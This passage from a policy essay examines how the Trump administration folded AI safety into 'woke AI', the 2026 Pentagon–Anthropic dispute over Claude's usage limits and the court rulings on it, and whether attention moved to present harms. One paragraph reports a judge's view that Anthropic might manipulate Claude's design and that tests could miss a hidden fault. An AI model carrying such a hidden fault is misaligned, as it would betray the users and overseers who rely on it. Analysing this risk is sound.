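Biden put both agendas in one executive order, and Trump revoked it in a list of 78 executive actions without discussing AI. If sharing an order was the main reason both were rejected, measures with a separate legal basis should have survived, and officials should have been willing to restore the safety rules without the equity provisions. Both happened to some extent. The testing center and NIST's risk framework outlasted the order, and the 2026 measures on frontier AI contain no fairness provisions.

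The fact that one order contained both agendas can't explain what officials did after January 2025, when they could treat the two separately. In March, NIST removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its partners' research agreement. The administration opposed both Colorado's bias law and California's frontier law, though they came from different legislatures. Trump could also have restored the reporting duty by itself at any time, since the Defense Production Act still allowed it. The single order explains why both agendas fell on the same day and why Trump said nothing about one of them, but the coalition explains more of what followed.

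### How "woke" came to cover safety limits

In the July 2025 order, "woke AI" meant models that gave slanted answers, especially about race and sex. Within a few months, officials were also using the term for safety policies. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in an October post, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Within a few days of that post, he also accused the company of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", according to 404 Media. The California law he criticized most was SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk.

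Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also described limits on military use as ideological. His January 2026 AI strategy put the ban on ideological "tuning" and the "any lawful use" terms in the same section, titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). In a speech that month, he promised AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", then added that it "will not be woke", Gizmodo reports.

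Anthropic was already negotiating with the Pentagon over such limits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who had also ruled in the Workday hiring case, set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked the company to drop all its restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

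On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to require safety reports, to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then attacked "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Neither man accused Claude of giving slanted answers or treating people differently by race or sex.

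A slanted answer and a forbidden use are alike in that the developer's values may override the customer's. This describes the surveillance limit fairly well. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which is a political judgment, even if many people share it. The weapons limit was mostly technical, because Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to kill people without human supervision. Manufacturers that warn against using their products for dangerous jobs are not usually expressing an ideology.

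The government's best argument was about who makes decisions in war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who handled the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the military call them in real time to request exceptions. A commander under attack can't wait for a vendor to answer. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argued that a company can decline the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

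Anthropic replied that it had no such veto. Its limits were terms in a contract, and it could not see what the military asked Claude, change a deployed model or shut one down. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

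Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief.

| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defense procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal supply chains |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
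| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| On free speech | unlawful retaliation | no violation of the Constitution |
| Latest step | government expected to contest the ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

Lin had strong evidence that the Pentagon did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive areas. Its lawyers also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their only remaining argument was that officials could not trust the company.

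In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that claim, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The fear makes most sense for future versions of Claude, because Anthropic would have to train and supply them, and a test might miss a hidden fault. But there was little evidence that Anthropic would plant one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

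The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Anthropic, despite the August ruling against it. On November 20, the request for a rehearing was still undecided, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Anthropic had signed Trump's accord on AI safety four days after losing in Washington.

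The dispute bears on Sacks's argument because his greatest fear was a government that uses its power over AI companies to enforce its own politics. If Lin is right about the motive, Sacks's own administration has provided one of the clearest examples of this.

### Did attention move to present harms?

On the simplest version of the distraction argument, a government that stops worrying about catastrophe should have more attention, money and law to spare for harms AI already does. The Trump administration largely stopped in 2025, and very little moved toward fairness:

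- **Money.** The testing center's budget stayed at about $10 million, so there was no saving for a civil-rights office to receive.
- **Staff.** The EEOC lost many of the statisticians and economists best able to check whether a hiring model discriminates.
- **Law.** Trump ended the frontier reporting duty in January and turned against disparate impact in April.

Officials gave their attention to data centers, exports, state laws and ideological bias instead.

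Policies against some other present harms fared better than policies against discrimination. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But the Senate had already passed a version in December 2024, while Biden's order was in force, so lawmakers had not needed to drop the catastrophic-risk agenda to make time for it. Sacks also told Hugh Hewitt that the administration would not challenge the states over child safety. Parents and Republican politicians had pressed for action on both issues. Action against algorithmic discrimination had no such support in the party, even after the debate about superintelligence quieted.

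These events are evidence against the idea that attention automatically shifts from one agenda to the other, but they are much weaker evidence about a government that wants to pursue both. Suppose an agency has six specialists testing frontier models and four testing for bias, and its director, alarmed by a new model, moves two of the bias specialists to frontier work. That is the mechanism behind the distraction argument, and it could easily happen under a director who cares about both. Trump's officials did not want bias specialists in the first place, so their record can't show how often such transfers occur.

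Other governments made different choices. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on security, not bias, which looks more like the trade-off described in the distraction argument. Judging whether fairness lost anything overall would require checking what happened to the British regulators that handle discrimination. California, by contrast, passed SB 53, an AI safety law, in the same year that its civil-rights rules on automated hiring took effect. Its legislature and regulators together managed both, though a large state has more staff to divide than most.

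The events of 2026 are just as hard to interpret. Federal concern about catastrophe grew that summer, and in August the FTC gave up disparate-impact cases. The new concern is unlikely to have caused the FTC's decision, though a supporter of the distraction argument could point to the timing. Trump had ordered agencies to abandon the disparate-impact doctrine more than a year before he signed the June order on frontier models.

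### Safety and fairness advocates after 2025

The two groups of advocates were sometimes on the same side because the administration threatened both. AI safety advocates opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, and EPIC objected when the Action Plan seemed to revive it. Anthropic also opposed the moratorium, and 404 Media traces Sacks's "Woke AI" accusation partly to that opposition. Anthropic did not join the wider opposition to Trump in response. Its co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

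The Pentagon dispute produced the clearest example of cooperation. In March 2026 the ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had both criticized weak protections against biased government AI, asked to support Anthropic in court (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a joint brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. Saif Khan joined another brief with Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. Several technology trade associations also backed the company.

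The alliance was limited. Civil-liberties groups have long been concerned about surveillance and retaliation against critics, so they could defend Anthropic on both issues without agreeing that AI might escape human control. The two camps diverged on other subjects. In July 2025 Anthropic praised parts of the Action Plan, which contained nothing on discrimination, while Color of Change and dozens of other organizations launched a rival plan.

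The two camps openly blamed each other less often than their earlier quarrel might suggest. AI Now's leaders, who work mainly on present harms, blamed the Action Plan on large technology companies, not on people worried about extinction. The clearest exception is Mark MacCarthy, who wrote "good riddance" to AI safety after the Paris summit. He did not want governments to downgrade bias too, but within three months Trump had ordered agencies to stop enforcing the main doctrine against biased algorithms.
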